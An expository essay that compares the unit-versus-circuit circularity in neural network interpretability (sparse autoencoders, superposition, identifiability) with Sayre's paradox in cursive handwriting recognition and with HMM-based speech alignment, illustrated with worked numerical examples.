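# The circularity between finding units and finding circuits in neural network interpretability

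## Units, circuits and why each seems to need the other

In 1973 the philosopher Kenneth Sayre described a dilemma in the machine reading of handwriting, now called Sayre's paradox. A program cannot recognise a word in joined-up writing until it has divided the word into letters, and it cannot determine where to divide it until it has recognised the word.

Interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs, has a similar difficulty. To explain how a network does something, researchers split its internal activity into parts and trace how the parts affect one another. But the right split seems to depend on what the network computes, which is what they are trying to find out. No published work appears to compare the two fields at length, so the parallel is an argument that still needs testing. For both fields, "unit" here means any part into which someone divides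 a signal or a computation in order to analyse it, such as a letter, a speech sound or a neuron.

The parallel with handwriting is imperfect because the designers of a handwriting reader already know the alphabet and only need to find where each letter begins and ends. No such list of units exists for a neural network, so a researcher has to work out what the units are as well as where each one occurs.

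### Layers, weights and activations

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. A typical layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a table of numbers called weights, adds an offset, applies a simple non-linear step such as setting negative values to zero, and passes the result on. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the outputs fit the examples, after which the weights stay fixed. The vector of numbers that a layer produces for a given input is called its activation, and it changes from one input to the next. Each coordinate of this vector is, roughly, a neuron.

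Most current language models are transformers, whose layers share a running total called the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the total after layer ℓ as a plain sum:

h_ℓ = h_0 + everything that the components of layers 1 to ℓ have added

Here h_0 encodes the input. The sum lets a researcher identify each component's contribution. But a later layer receives a single vector, with nothing to mark where one piece of information stops and another begins.

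Researchers split the vector because a network has far too many possible inputs to examine one by one. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, an informal note of June 2022, Olah points out that programmers who reverse-engineer compiled software face the same problem. They get around it by reading the code, which is a finite description of what the program does on every input. In Olah's analogy, the weights are the binary instructions and the activations are the memory. Someone reading the binary has to segment the memory into variables and then say what each one stands for.

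### Features and superposition

Neurons are an obvious candidate for the variables. In layers that apply a non-linear step to each coordinate separately, there is a reason to expect properties to line up with single neurons. The residual stream has no such step, so its axes have no special standing. Many neurons are also polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Calling one of these "the neuron for blue" would be wrong, because it also fires for something else and affects the output when it does.

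Researchers have therefore moved to features. A feature is a property that the network represents. Researchers usually assume that it corresponds to a direction in activation space, so that projecting the activation onto that direction measures how strongly the property is present. Features are hard to define precisely. Olah objects that if any function of the input counts as a feature, then "car or cat" is as good a feature as "car". Olah prefers to call features the independent units into which a representation decomposes, but admits that this is fuzzy. Barez and colleagues require a geometric structure in activation space whose activation both predicts a concept and has a causal bearing on it. This causal requirement matters for the circularity because whether something counts as a unit then depends partly on what the rest of the network does with it.

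A leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, so features must share neurons. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, two features in one dimension. Each feature is 0 or 1, and the layer stores h = f₁ − f₂. A positive value means the first feature is on, and a negative value means the second is on. The code fails only when both are on, because they cancel and h is 0, just as it is when both are off. If each feature is on independently one time in a hundred, this happens one time in ten thousand, and a decoder that clips negative values recovers about 99% of each feature's variance. The best linear decoder recovers half, however rare the features are. Superposition therefore loses little information when features are sparse and the decoder is non-linear.

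A polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition, however. If two features each have their own neuron and both feature directions are rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, yet the directions are still perpendicular and there are no more features than neurons. Barez and colleagues accordingly treat superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Either way, single neurons are the wrong units. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls any method that can list a network's features a "solution to superposition", which makes finding units a separate problem.

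### Sparse dictionaries and what their training ignores

The most common attempt to list a network's units uses a sparse dictionary, a large set of directions learned from data, of which only a few are needed to rebuild any one activation. Neuroscientists and signal-processing researchers developed the idea for images and other signals. An activation h is approximately Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and z gives the amount of each. Both D and z are unknown at the start.

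A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns such a dictionary. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, who trained a collection of them on the Qwen3 language models, give the standard equations. With h for the activation and z for its sparse code, they are:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

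The first line, the encoder, turns an activation into a code. W_enc and b_enc are learned weights and offsets, and σ is a non-linear function that sets many entries to zero. The second line rebuilds the activation as ĥ. The columns of W_dec are the dictionary, and there are many more of them than h has coordinates. The loss adds the squared error of the rebuilt activation to a penalty on the total size of the code, weighted by λ. Penalizing the number of non-zero entries would be more direct, but that number is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient can't guide training. Each entry of the learned dictionary is called a latent rather than a feature because it may not match a feature that the network uses.

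The SAE loss depends only on the activation h, its reconstruction and the code, not on what later layers do with h. Replacing the weights of every later layer with random ones would leave h unchanged, so an SAE trained with the same settings would learn the same dictionary. Defenders of the method reply that the original training shaped h to serve those later layers, so its statistics should carry traces of how they use it. That is a reasonable hope, but the loss does not require the dictionary to reflect that use.

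A small example shows how a sparse dictionary can fail to find the units a network uses. Suppose a layer represents red, blue, square and circle along four perpendicular directions of length 1, and every input is one coloured shape. On a red square, h = red + square. Consider two dictionaries with four latents each, both of which rebuild h perfectly. The first has a latent for each colour and each shape, so it uses two latents at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. The second has a latent for each combination, so it uses only "red square" at strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. The loss is therefore lower for the second dictionary, whether or not any later layer uses "red square" as a single unit.

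The Apollo Research forum post *activation space interpretability may be doomed* uses the same example of colours and shapes to distinguish features of the activations, which help describe the activations' statistics, from features of the model, which the model uses in its computations. Its writers add in the comments that in other set-ups the separate properties give the sparser dictionary, and that this would not show that the network uses them either. Some SAEs have losses that do depend on later layers. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) trains such SAEs and calls the plain loss "local".

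### Circuits

A circuit is a set of units and the connections among them that together produce a behaviour. Barez and colleagues define it as a subgraph of the network's full computational graph, whose nodes are components or features and whose edges are flows of information between them. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a vision network that recognises rectangles. Some parts detect edges, others detect right angles, and a last part checks that there are four right angles. Explaining a network this way requires identifying both the algorithm and where in the network each step takes place.

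Some circuit research uses ready-made parts of the network as its nodes, such as whole layers or attention heads (the components of a transformer that move information between positions in a text). This is still a choice of units, made by default. If one head does two jobs, a graph that treats it as a single node cannot show them separately.

### The circle as an argument

With these definitions the circularity takes three premises.

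1. A circuit is a relation among units, so finding a circuit requires units.
2. The right units are the ones that the network's computation uses.
3. Knowing which units the computation uses requires knowing the circuit.

It seems to follow that nobody can find either units or circuits. The closest published statement of this problem is Olah's, which is about ordinary programs. A line such as y = x + 5 is "meaningless unless one understands what y and x are", but x and y get their meaning from the operations that use them. Olah concludes only that finding understandable variables is arguably the central task.

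The first premise is true by definition, but philosophers would question the second. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) uses the old image of carving nature at its joints, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) replies that the image assumes there are joints to find. A biologist may describe the same process as an exchange between organs, cells or molecules, and none of these is the only correct description of the mechanism. If networks are like this, "the right units" has no meaning until someone specifies what the explanation is for. This weakens the second premise but doesn't remove it, because for a given purpose, such as predicting what the network will do on new inputs, some units are still better than others, and how the network computes determines which ones.

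The third premise depends largely on how complete the knowledge has to be. In practice, researchers start from a guess about either the units or the circuits. They may learn features and then trace circuits among them, or propose an algorithm and then look for activations that represent its variables. Whether they can correct that guess later depends on which of three different problems the circularity refers to.

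### Impossibility

The circularity argument does not prove that finding units and circuits is impossible. Even if each depends on the other, it does not follow that one must be finished before the other can begin, because two unknowns that constrain each other can be solved for together. For example, neither x = 10 − y nor y = x − 4 is enough to determine x and y on its own, but together they have exactly one solution, x = 7 and y = 3.

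In a sparse autoencoder, for example, the best dictionary and the best codes depend on each other, and training adjusts both together. Researchers can also start from a network's inputs and outputs, which lie outside the circle. As Olah notes, people generally understand these, and in some special architectures that is enough to describe every operation without naming any variable in between. Reverse engineers face the same circularity with large compiled programs, and they do eventually make sense of them.

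### Estimation

The remaining option is joint inference, which means searching for the units and the circuit together and using evidence about each to revise the other. One could score any proposed pair of units and circuit by how well the units reconstruct the activations, how well the circuit predicts what later layers do, and how complicated the whole account is, and then look for the pair with the best score.

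Finding units and circuits together can be very hard without being paradoxical. An obvious procedure is to improve the circuit while holding the units fixed, then improve the units while holding the circuit fixed, and repeat. This can stall. Suppose the search has settled on four units that each combine a colour and a shape, such as "red square", with a circuit that fits them, when the better account has separate units for colours and shapes. Changing only the units breaks the circuit, and changing only the circuit leaves it without the nodes it needs. Either change alone makes the score worse, so the search stops at an inferior pair.

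Even the smaller problem of learning a dictionary is like this. Shi and colleagues cite an analysis by Tang and colleagues (2026) that treats sparse dictionary learning as piecewise biconvex. Roughly, this means that within a given region, the search is well-behaved when either unknown is held fixed, but not when both vary. Better starting points and algorithms help with this sort of problem, as does more computing power.

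### Identifiability

The evidence cannot settle which units or circuits are right if two different answers fit it equally well. In statistics, a model is identifiable when the evidence allows only one setting of its parameters, up to harmless relabelling. For a dictionary, harmless relabelling means reordering the latents or changing their sign or scale. Méloux and colleagues apply the idea to explanations of networks, calling a method identifiable if two incompatible explanations can never both meet its standards of validity.

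Their notion of incompatibility is deliberately narrow. Two explanations conflict only if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, yet describe different algorithms or locate the same algorithm in different parts of the network. A coarse explanation and a fine one therefore don't conflict, which answers part of what Williams and colleagues say about levels.

In the arithmetic example, this happens if the first equation is x + y = 10 and the second is 2x + 2y = 20. They are easy to solve together but have infinitely many solutions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the equivalent problem for dictionaries, where no objective based on reconstruction alone can reliably separate two features that always occur together. When f₁ and f₂ always equal the same value f, the activation is f(w₁ + w₂), so any other two directions with the same sum fit just as well.

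Evidence from later layers does not always determine the choice of units. In the coloured shapes example, suppose a later neuron responds to red. With colours and shapes as units, the circuit has one edge, from "red". With combinations as units, it has two equal edges, from "red square" and "red circle". Both circuits give the neuron exactly the right value on every input, and each is the correct circuit for its own units. A perfect joint search would therefore return two self-consistent pairs of units and circuits, so solving the estimation problem can leave the identifiability problem unsolved. Choosing between the pairs would require a further preference, such as one for fewer edges. That preference favours colours and shapes here, but would favour combinations if the later neuron responded only to red squares.

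The forum post *Or, partly against discussion about generic "features" in mechanistic interpretability* takes a similar case further. In its example, a network sorts twenty images of red or blue eggs and cubes. One can describe the network with two features (redness and cubeness), four (one per type of object) or twenty (one per image), and all three descriptions are accurate on those images. The post argues that there may be no unique clean algorithm that the network "truly" implements, and that a description by cases is often good enough for testing.

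More evidence or stronger assumptions can sometimes restore a single answer. Shi and colleagues describe a result by Liu (2026) that recovers hidden directions in a certain class of functions, provided the algorithm can choose its inputs and observe the noisy outputs. An SAE usually has only a sample of activations from existing text. Such theorems also hold only under certain conditions, and we can't tell from a plausible-looking latent whether a real network meets them.

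Whether the lack of a unique answer is a serious fault depends on what people want the explanation for. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it supports prediction and intervention, so they would accept two decompositions that do equally well. But that comparison covers only the inputs and interventions tried so far. Two accounts that agree on twenty images may disagree on another, and then at most one of them has mechanistic faithfulness, meaning that it computes the result in the way the network does, beyond giving the same output. For anyone who wants to know how a network will behave in untested situations, the choice of units therefore remains open even when the decompositions do equally well on every available test.

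## Handwriting recognition, 1973 to 1998

A program for reading printed text can store a standard image, or template, of each letter and compare each letter on the page with all the templates. The program must first isolate each letter's patch of ink. White gaps separate the letters in print, and forms with a box for each letter make the writer separate them. Joined writing has no such gaps. Its letters also change shape with their neighbours, as Fischer, Liwicki and Ingold (2021) point out in *Conclusions and Future Trends*, so a template often fits badly even when the program has isolated the letter correctly. A bad fit is therefore weak evidence that the program has cut in the wrong place.

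Researchers at Bell Telephone Laboratories tried two approaches around 1960. *Preprocessing Techniques for Cursive Script Word Recognition* (Brown and Ganapathy, 1983) describes how Frishkopf treated each word as a single complex symbol, while Harmon cut the word into letters and recognised them one by one. Frishkopf's method avoids cutting, but the program needs a separate description of every word it is supposed to read. Harmon's method runs into Sayre's paradox. By about 1965 many of these researchers had moved to speech recognition. Many had used handwriting as a simpler medium for studying how to segment speech sounds.

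Sayre's 1973 paper, *Machine recognition of handwritten words*, describes a program that segmented words as part of recognising them. The program read 79% of 84 test words correctly, but with so few words the true rate could easily have been 70% or 87%. Unlike later pen-based systems, it received no information about the order of the strokes.

On a strict reading, Sayre's paradox rules out only programs that finish segmenting before they start recognising, or the reverse, and Sayre's own program did not work that way. Keeler and Rumelhart, who worked on neural networks for the same problem, call the paradox an "apparent dilemma" and propose to segment and recognise simultaneously.

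Programs that cut a word into letters before recognising it could sometimes place the cuts well. *Recognizing Off-Line Cursive Handwriting* (Yanikoglu and Sandon, 1994) describes a system that segmented words and then passed the letters to a neural network. On several hundred test words from seven writers, it segmented 96% correctly but recognised only 52%, so good cuts were not enough to read the word. Still, the program could usually place the cuts without knowing the word, which suggests that, at least for these writers, the paradox overstates how much segmentation depends on recognition.

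### Over-segmentation

*Strategies in character segmentation* (Casey and Lecolinet, 1995), a review of the field, uses the term "dissection" for cutting an image by its general features alone. Over-segmentation also starts with such cuts, but the program cuts at every plausible place, including many wrong ones, and then uses the letter recogniser to select which cuts to keep. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) describes this method in full, though it was already standard by then.

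Suppose a program cuts a word into four pieces of ink: an open bowl, a tall upright, a small ring and a shape with a tail. The bowl alone looks like "c" and the upright alone like "l", but together they make a "d". The upright also makes a passable "b" with the ring.

The program represents the possible groupings as a graph. Its nodes are the start of the word, the three cuts and the end. An arc joins two nodes if the ink between them could be a single letter, so one arc covers the bowl, another covers the upright, and a third covers both. Every path from start to end uses each piece of ink exactly once, so each is one way of grouping the pieces into letters.

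Next, the recogniser gives each arc a penalty for every letter of the alphabet, with a lower penalty for a better match. Suppose the penalties for each arc's most likely letter are 0.5 for "c", 0.6 for "l", 0.9 for "d", 0.3 for "o" (the ring), 0.4 for "b" and 0.2 for "g" (the shape with a tail). The three readings compare as follows.

| Reading | Grouping of the pieces | Total penalty | Average per letter |
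|---|---|---|---|
| cbg | bowl; upright and ring; tail | 1.1 | 0.37 |
| dog | bowl and upright; ring; tail | 1.4 | 0.47 |
| clog | each piece separately | 1.6 | 0.40 |

Listing every path soon becomes impractical. Twenty pieces allow 524,288 groupings if neighbouring pieces can combine freely. Dynamic programming avoids the list by storing only the cheapest way to reach each node:

v(n) = the smallest value of v(m) + penalty(m, n), over all arcs that lead from an earlier node m to n

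Here v is 0 at the start and 0.5 after the bowl. After the upright it is the smaller of 0.5 + 0.6 and 0 + 0.9, which is 0.9. After the ring it is the smaller of 0.9 + 0.3 and 0.5 + 0.4, which is again 0.9, and at the end it is 1.1. The program then traces its choices backwards to recover the path. It examines each arc once, and twenty pieces have at most 210 arcs. *Shortest Path Segmentation*, by Burges, Matan and colleagues, describes the whole task as finding the shortest path through the graph, which gives the best reading.

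In this example the shortest path spells "cbg". To correct this, the program uses a word list. It runs the same search but also records the letters read so far on each path, and drops a path as soon as those letters do not begin any word on the list. That removes the paths that begin with "cb" and leaves "dog" and "clog", of which "dog" has the lower total.

The result depends on how the program combines the penalties. Adding them up favours readings with fewer letters, because each extra letter adds a penalty. If the program averaged them per letter instead, "clog" would win. The ink doesn't determine which rule is right. Choosing whether to use separate colours and shapes or their combinations required a similar extra preference.

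Over-segmentation avoids the paradox by postponing the choice of cuts. Rules propose many cuts without identifying the word, and the recognizer then selects among them by reading the whole word. Many of the proposed cuts can be wrong, but the right ones must be included, because later steps cannot restore a cut that was never proposed. The equivalent in interpretability would be to keep several candidate sets of units until circuits have been built from them, and then choose among the sets by how well the whole account works.

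Cutting up the string also makes recognition harder, because most of the pieces are not letters and the recogniser has to give them high penalties under every label. Denker and Burges (1992), in *Image Segmentation and Recognition*, found it "somewhat surprising" that a very good recogniser of single characters is not in general a good basis for reading strings of them. A recogniser trained only on complete letters has not learned to reject half of one. People also find fragments awkward to label. LeCun and colleagues ask whether the right half of a cut-up "4" should count as a "1" or as no character, and whether the right half of an "8" should count as a "3".

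### Cutting by rule and learning where to cut

The cuts can come from rules or from the recogniser. Schenkel, Weissman and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Recognition-based Segmentation of On-Line Hand-printed Words*, using capital letters written with an electronic pen. Their INSEG system ("input segmentation") used over-segmentation, with gaps and pen lifts as candidate cuts. Their OUTSEG system ("output segmentation") moved a window along the pen's path in small steps, without candidate cuts. At each step, it scored all 26 letters and a "nil" option for positions that showed no complete letter.

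OUTSEG then needed a way to tell one long letter from two short ones. In "LOOP", for example, it recognises the same "O" in several neighbouring windows. The program let a letter repeat from one step to the next, but required at least one "nil" between two different letters or two copies of the same letter. A path that goes from "O" to "nil" and back to "O" therefore contains two letters, and the cut falls somewhere in the "nil" stretch.

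Both systems had to learn to reject fragments. Schenkel and colleagues used the wrong candidates from their segmentation as negative examples when training the recogniser, which more than halved the error rates. The table gives the percentage of words each system misread. The short words had up to five letters, and the English words could have any length.

| | INSEG | OUTSEG |
|---|---|---|
| Short words, with dictionary | 15% | 17% |
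| English words, with dictionary | 13% | 21% |
| Short words, no dictionary | 18% | 21% |
| English words, no dictionary | 33% | 48% |

INSEG did better in every comparison, but the test suited it. Nearly all the writers lifted the pen between letters, so its rule for proposing cuts was nearly always right. When a writer did join two letters, INSEG had no cut to choose there, but OUTSEG could still separate them. Schenkel and colleagues expected OUTSEG to do better on joined writing but had no direct evidence. They did show that a good rule can beat a learned method when the boundaries are marked in the signal.

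Flann, in *Recognition-based Segmentation of On-line Cursive Handwriting*, dealt with joined writing, again from an electronic pen. The program started a new stroke wherever the pen's vertical speed reached zero or the writer lifted or lowered the pen. A letter could span one to six strokes, and the number for the same letter could change with the letter after it. Flann therefore trained six neural networks, one for each length, and applied each to every run of strokes of its length. Each network also took as input the stroke on either side of the run, because neighbouring letters affect a letter's shape, and had a class called "other" for fragments that were not letters.

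The program then searched the possible segmentations, extending the partial reading with the lowest average penalty first. If the writer formed the first letter badly, a search from the left could abandon the correct word early, so the program also searched from the right. It needed a dictionary to rule out some wrong readings. The strokes in one sample of "are" also fitted "cvre", which Flann calls a reasonable segmentation, and only the list of 10,748 words excluded it.

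Ten people each wrote about 100 words. When the program trained on other samples from the same writer, it misread 6.2% of words on average, with a range from 1.7% to 15.5% across writers. When it trained on nine writers and read the tenth, the average rose to 10.8%, with a range from 5.2% to 31.1%. A search over segmentations could therefore read joined writing with a large vocabulary, although its accuracy depended heavily on the writer. The program still relied on people to segment words, because they had cut its training samples into letters by hand.

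### Training from whole words

LeCun and colleagues removed most of that manual work with graph transformer networks, an idea Bottou, Le Cun and Bengio (1997) had published a year earlier in *Global Training of Document Processing Systems using Graph Transformer Networks*. The parts of these systems pass graphs to one another, such as the graph of possible readings, and the adjustable parts can all be trained together. *Energy-Based Models for Sequence Labeling* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 2005) describes the set-up with three variables: the image X, the sequence of labels Y and the path Z through the graph. Training supplies only the image of a word (X) and its transcript (Y), so the system has to work out Z.

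If the transcript for the same four pieces of ink is "clog", the program keeps only the paths that spell "clog" and picks the one with the lowest total penalty. Only one path spells it here, with a total penalty of 1.6, and the simplest training method uses that total as the loss. A small rise in any penalty on this path raises the loss by the same amount, and the other penalties don't affect it, so the derivative of the loss is 1 for each penalty on the path and 0 for the rest.

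Backpropagation, the standard way of calculating how each weight in a network affects its error, carries these ones and zeros back into the recogniser. The same recogniser scores every piece of ink, so the program adds up the adjustments from all the pieces and changes the shared weights once. Although choosing the path with the lowest total is an all-or-nothing step, backpropagation still works because the minimum changes smoothly except where two totals tie. An error in reading a word can therefore correct how the recogniser scores a single letter, without anyone having marked where that letter is. As the recogniser improves, a different path may have the lowest total, and the next round of training then uses the new cuts.

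### The collapse problem

LeCun and colleagues say this method has a potentially fatal flaw, which they call the collapse problem. The loss falls whenever the penalties on the correct path fall, even if the other penalties fall too. If its parameters allow it, the recogniser can therefore give every letter a tiny penalty on every image. The loss is then close to its minimum on the whole training set, but the recogniser's output no longer depends on its input.

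One defence is to restrict what the recogniser can output. LeCun and colleagues gave each character a fixed pattern of 84 numbers and set the penalty to the squared distance between that pattern and the network's last layer. No output can match two different patterns at once, so the penalties cannot all reach their minimum together. Training can still get stuck near a constant output. If the patterns are adjustable, they can all converge to a single one, and the full collapse returns. Hidden Markov models avoid the problem because their probabilities must add up to one, so making one outcome more likely makes others less likely.

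Discriminative training instead changes the loss so that it compares the correct reading with wrong ones. A simple version subtracts the total for the best path overall from the total for the best correct path. If the word list contains "dog" and "clog", and "clog" is correct, the loss is 1.6 for "clog" minus 1.4 for "dog", or 0.2. Training now lowers the penalties for "c" and "l" and raises the penalty for reading the bowl and upright as "d". The "o" and "g" are on both paths, so their contributions cancel.

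LeCun and colleagues say that this loss reduces the risk of collapse. It does not exclude it, since a recogniser that gives zero penalties to everything still has a loss of 0 − 0 = 0. They also object that training stops as soon as the correct reading ties with the best wrong one. For their handwriting systems they used a loss that takes every path into account:

loss = −log ( sum of e^(−total) over correct paths / sum of e^(−total) over all paths )

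The fraction is the estimated probability of the correct reading. For "clog" it is about 0.45, which gives a loss of 0.80. A recogniser that gave everything a zero penalty could not distinguish the two words, so it would score one half and its loss would stay at 0.69. A recogniser that learned to tell them apart could bring the loss close to 0. This version also adds together different segmentations that spell the same word, so several fairly good ways of cutting one word can outweigh a single good way of cutting another.

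A joint search for units and circuits in a neural network would need the same kind of protection. If its score measured only agreement between the two, the highest-scoring answer could be a set of units that never change and a circuit that predicts them perfectly. The score would have to include something the search cannot alter, such as the network's activations or outputs, and penalise accounts that fit every input equally well.

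### How much joint training helped

LeCun and colleagues tested two systems for reading lower-case words from an electronic pen. Both trained first on about 100,000 isolated characters and then on 3,500 whole words. The test set had 881 words by writers not represented in the training data. With over-segmentation and no dictionary, whole-word training reduced the share of misread words from 22.5% to 17%. With a dictionary of 25,461 words, the share fell from 4.6% to 3.2%, or from about 41 words to 28.

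Their other system resembled OUTSEG. It swept a recogniser across the whole word and used a hidden Markov model to interpret the scores. Whole-word training reduced its errors from 38% to 26% without a dictionary, a larger relative gain than over-segmentation's, but it still made many more errors. Over-segmentation had also done better in the earlier test, which used different data and a different recogniser. In separate demonstrations, though, a swept recogniser read digits so entangled that LeCun and colleagues thought over-segmentation would fail on many of them. Researchers eventually moved away from explicit cuts for joined writing, and by 2003, according to Vinciarelli's *Offline Cursive Handwriting*, few still tried to segment words into characters.

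Some of the improvement may have come from the extra 3,500 words of training data, because the "before" figures are for recognisers trained only on isolated characters. The bank-cheque reader in the same paper is even weaker evidence. At an error rate of 1%, it read 82% of 646 machine-printed business cheques and rejected the rest, while its predecessor read 68%. But LeCun and colleagues attribute little of this gain to joint training, which had adjusted only a small part of the system. They credit a larger recogniser with more training data, better use of the rules for how people write amounts, and a design that was easier to tune.

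Information about the whole word also helped without joint training. Before any whole-word training, LeCun and colleagues reduced word errors from 7.3% to 4.6% by adjusting the size and slope of the whole word first, instead of cutting it up and adjusting each character. A dictionary of possible words helped far more than either this change or whole-word training. It reduced errors from 22.5% to 4.6% without whole-word training, whereas whole-word training without the dictionary reduced them only to 17%. The recogniser had also learned the alphabet from labelled examples before it had to find letters in words.

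## Speech recognition without marked boundaries

From the 1970s on, speech recognisers learned their units without isolated, labelled examples. Their designers supplied recordings and transcripts, and the training procedure matched each stretch of sound to a unit.

Speech looks harder to handle this way, because speakers run most of their words together and each sound changes with its neighbours, as joined letters do. James Baker at Carnegie Mellon University and Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM treated the boundaries as hidden quantities, using hidden Markov models (HMMs). Their programs assigned probabilities to the possible boundaries and could recognise words without fixing the boundaries first. Lawrence Rabiner's 1989 tutorial became the standard introduction to HMMs.

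### Adding up the alignments

An HMM treats a recording as the output of an unseen sequence of states. The program divides the recording into frames, which usually start 10 milliseconds apart. At each frame the model is in one state, which assigns a probability to each sound the frame might contain. The model then stays in that state or moves to the next. It typically represents a speech sound as a chain of three states, a word as a chain of sounds, and a sentence as a chain of words. A transcript therefore fixes the order of the states, leaving only their durations unknown.

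Each way of choosing these durations is an alignment. To measure how well a sequence of words fits a recording, the program adds up the probability of the recording under every alignment:

P(signal | words) = sum over all alignments of P(signal, alignment | words)

To choose between word sequences, it multiplies this figure by an estimate of how likely the words were in the first place.

Suppose a word consists of unit A followed by unit B, with one state each. The recording has four frames, with values 1, 1, 2, 2. The boundary can fall after the first, second or third frame, with equal prior probability. A produces a 1 with probability 0.6 and a 2 with probability 0.4, while B produces a 1 with probability 0.4 and a 2 with probability 0.6.

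| Boundary | Frames in A | Frames in B | Probability of the frames | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After frame 1 | 1 | 1 2 2 | 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.0864 | 0.286 |
| After frame 2 | 1 1 | 2 2 | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.1296 | 0.429 |
| After frame 3 | 1 1 2 | 2 | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.0864 | 0.286 |

The three probabilities add up to 0.3024. Each boundary had a one-in-three chance beforehand, so P(signal | words) is a third of that sum, about 0.101. The middle boundary is the most likely, at 0.43, but the other two together account for the remaining 0.57.

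Real recordings have too many alignments to list. One second of speech has about 100 frames, and if it contains ten units in a known order, there are about 1.7 trillion ways to place the boundaries. The forward algorithm gets the same total by keeping one running figure for each state:

α_t(j) = [ sum over states i of α_(t−1)(i) × P(j | i) ] × P(x_t | j)

Here α_t(j) is the joint probability of observing the first t frames and being in state j at frame t. P(j | i) is the probability of moving from state i to state j, and P(x_t | j) is the probability that state j produces the contents of frame t. Every alignment in the example has the same transition probabilities, so we can multiply them in at the end.

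| Frame | Reads | Total still in A | Total already in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.36 × 0.4 = 0.144 | (0.36 + 0.24) × 0.6 = 0.36 |
| 4 | 2 | not allowed | (0.144 + 0.36) × 0.6 = 0.3024 |

The last figure matches the total from the list. For the one-second recording, the work falls from 1.7 trillion alignments to about 2,000 small steps. If the program keeps the larger term at each step instead of adding the terms, it finds the single most probable alignment. This version, the Viterbi algorithm, is the same kind of search as finding the shortest path through a handwritten word. The main difference from over-segmentation is that every frame is a candidate boundary, so no rule has to propose the right cuts in advance.

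### Learning the units and the boundaries together

The example assumed the probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, but a recogniser has to learn them. If someone had marked the boundary in every training recording, the recogniser could estimate them by counting how often each unit produced a 1. Baum–Welch re-estimation uses fractional counts when the boundaries are unmarked.

Frame 1 always belongs to A, because A comes first. Frame 2 belongs to A if the boundary falls after frame 2 or frame 3, which has probability 0.714. Frame 3 belongs to A only if the boundary falls after it, with probability 0.286, and frame 4 always belongs to B. On average, A therefore has 1.714 frames that read 1 and 0.286 that read 2. The new estimate of P(1 | A) is 1.714 / 2, or 0.857. By the same reasoning, P(1 | B) falls to 0.143.

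The program then recalculates the boundaries with these new probabilities, and the middle one rises from 0.43 to 0.75, then to 0.88 after another round. Meanwhile, P(signal | words) rises from 0.101 to 0.240 and then 0.292. The sounds and the boundaries depend on each other, as in Sayre's paradox, but a rough guess about one is enough to improve the other.

The starting guess can be uninformative. If both units start with P(1) = 0.5, the three boundaries are equally likely, so frames 2 and 3 belong to A with probabilities of two thirds and one third. Re-estimation then gives P(1 | A) = 0.833 and P(1 | B) = 0.167, and the probability of the middle boundary rises to 0.71. Even if the starting values are reversed, with 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B, one round raises the value for A to 0.81. This works because the transcript places A at the beginning and B at the end, whatever the probabilities are.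 If the order of the units were unknown, equal starting values would never change, which is one reason why learning without transcripts is much harder.

Speech engineers call this a flat start. They give every speech sound the same initial model, averaged from all the recordings, and use the transcripts to differentiate the models. In a large collection, a sound such as "s" occurs in many words and positions, so its fractional counts gradually concentrate on the frames that those words have in common.

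### What the guarantee covers

Baum–Welch never makes the training recordings less probable. The proof compares the new probabilities with the old ones:

log P_new(signal) − log P_old(signal) ≥ average over alignments of log [ P_new(signal, alignment) / P_old(signal, alignment) ]

The average weights each alignment by its probability under the old model. The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. Re-estimation sets the new probabilities to maximize the right-hand side, which cannot be negative because leaving the model unchanged would make it 0.

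This guarantee does not ensure that training finds the best answer. Suppose A and B produce the ten frames 1 1 1 2 2 2 3 3 3 3. If the 2s belong to A, then A is an even mixture of 1s and 2s, and B is all 3s. If they belong to B, then A is all 1s, and B is a mixture of 2s and 3s. The first account makes the recording almost twice as probable. But if training reaches the second, it stays at that local optimum, because every small change to the probabilities makes the recording less likely.

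Even the better score is poor evidence about where the 2s belong, since it comes only from there being one more 3 than there are 1s or 2s. Suppose we also have a recording of another word, in which A is followed by a new unit, C, and the recording reads 1 1 1 4 4 4. The account in which A is all 1s then makes the two recordings together more than twice as probable as the other account does. As with features that always occur together, the new recording helps because it separates the pair, which more recordings of the same pair would not have done.

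### Forced alignment and finer units

Once a program has learned the sounds of speech, researchers can give it a recording and its transcript, and it will find the most probable boundaries. This is called forced alignment because the program has to use the words in the transcript. *Tradition or Innovation* (Rousso, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that forced alignment is 200 to 400 times faster than marking boundaries by hand. The most widely used program for this, the Montreal Forced Aligner (MFA), still uses HMMs.

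Alignments can also help choose better units. A "t" sounds different in "tea", "tree" and "water", so a single model of "t" blurs these sounds together. Recognisers therefore use triphones, which are sounds with a particular neighbour on each side. But 40 sounds give 64,000 possible triphones, and most are too rare to learn separately. The usual solution is to start with groups of contexts and split a group only where the split makes the training recordings sufficiently more probable. The number of versions of "t" in the recogniser therefore depends partly on the data.

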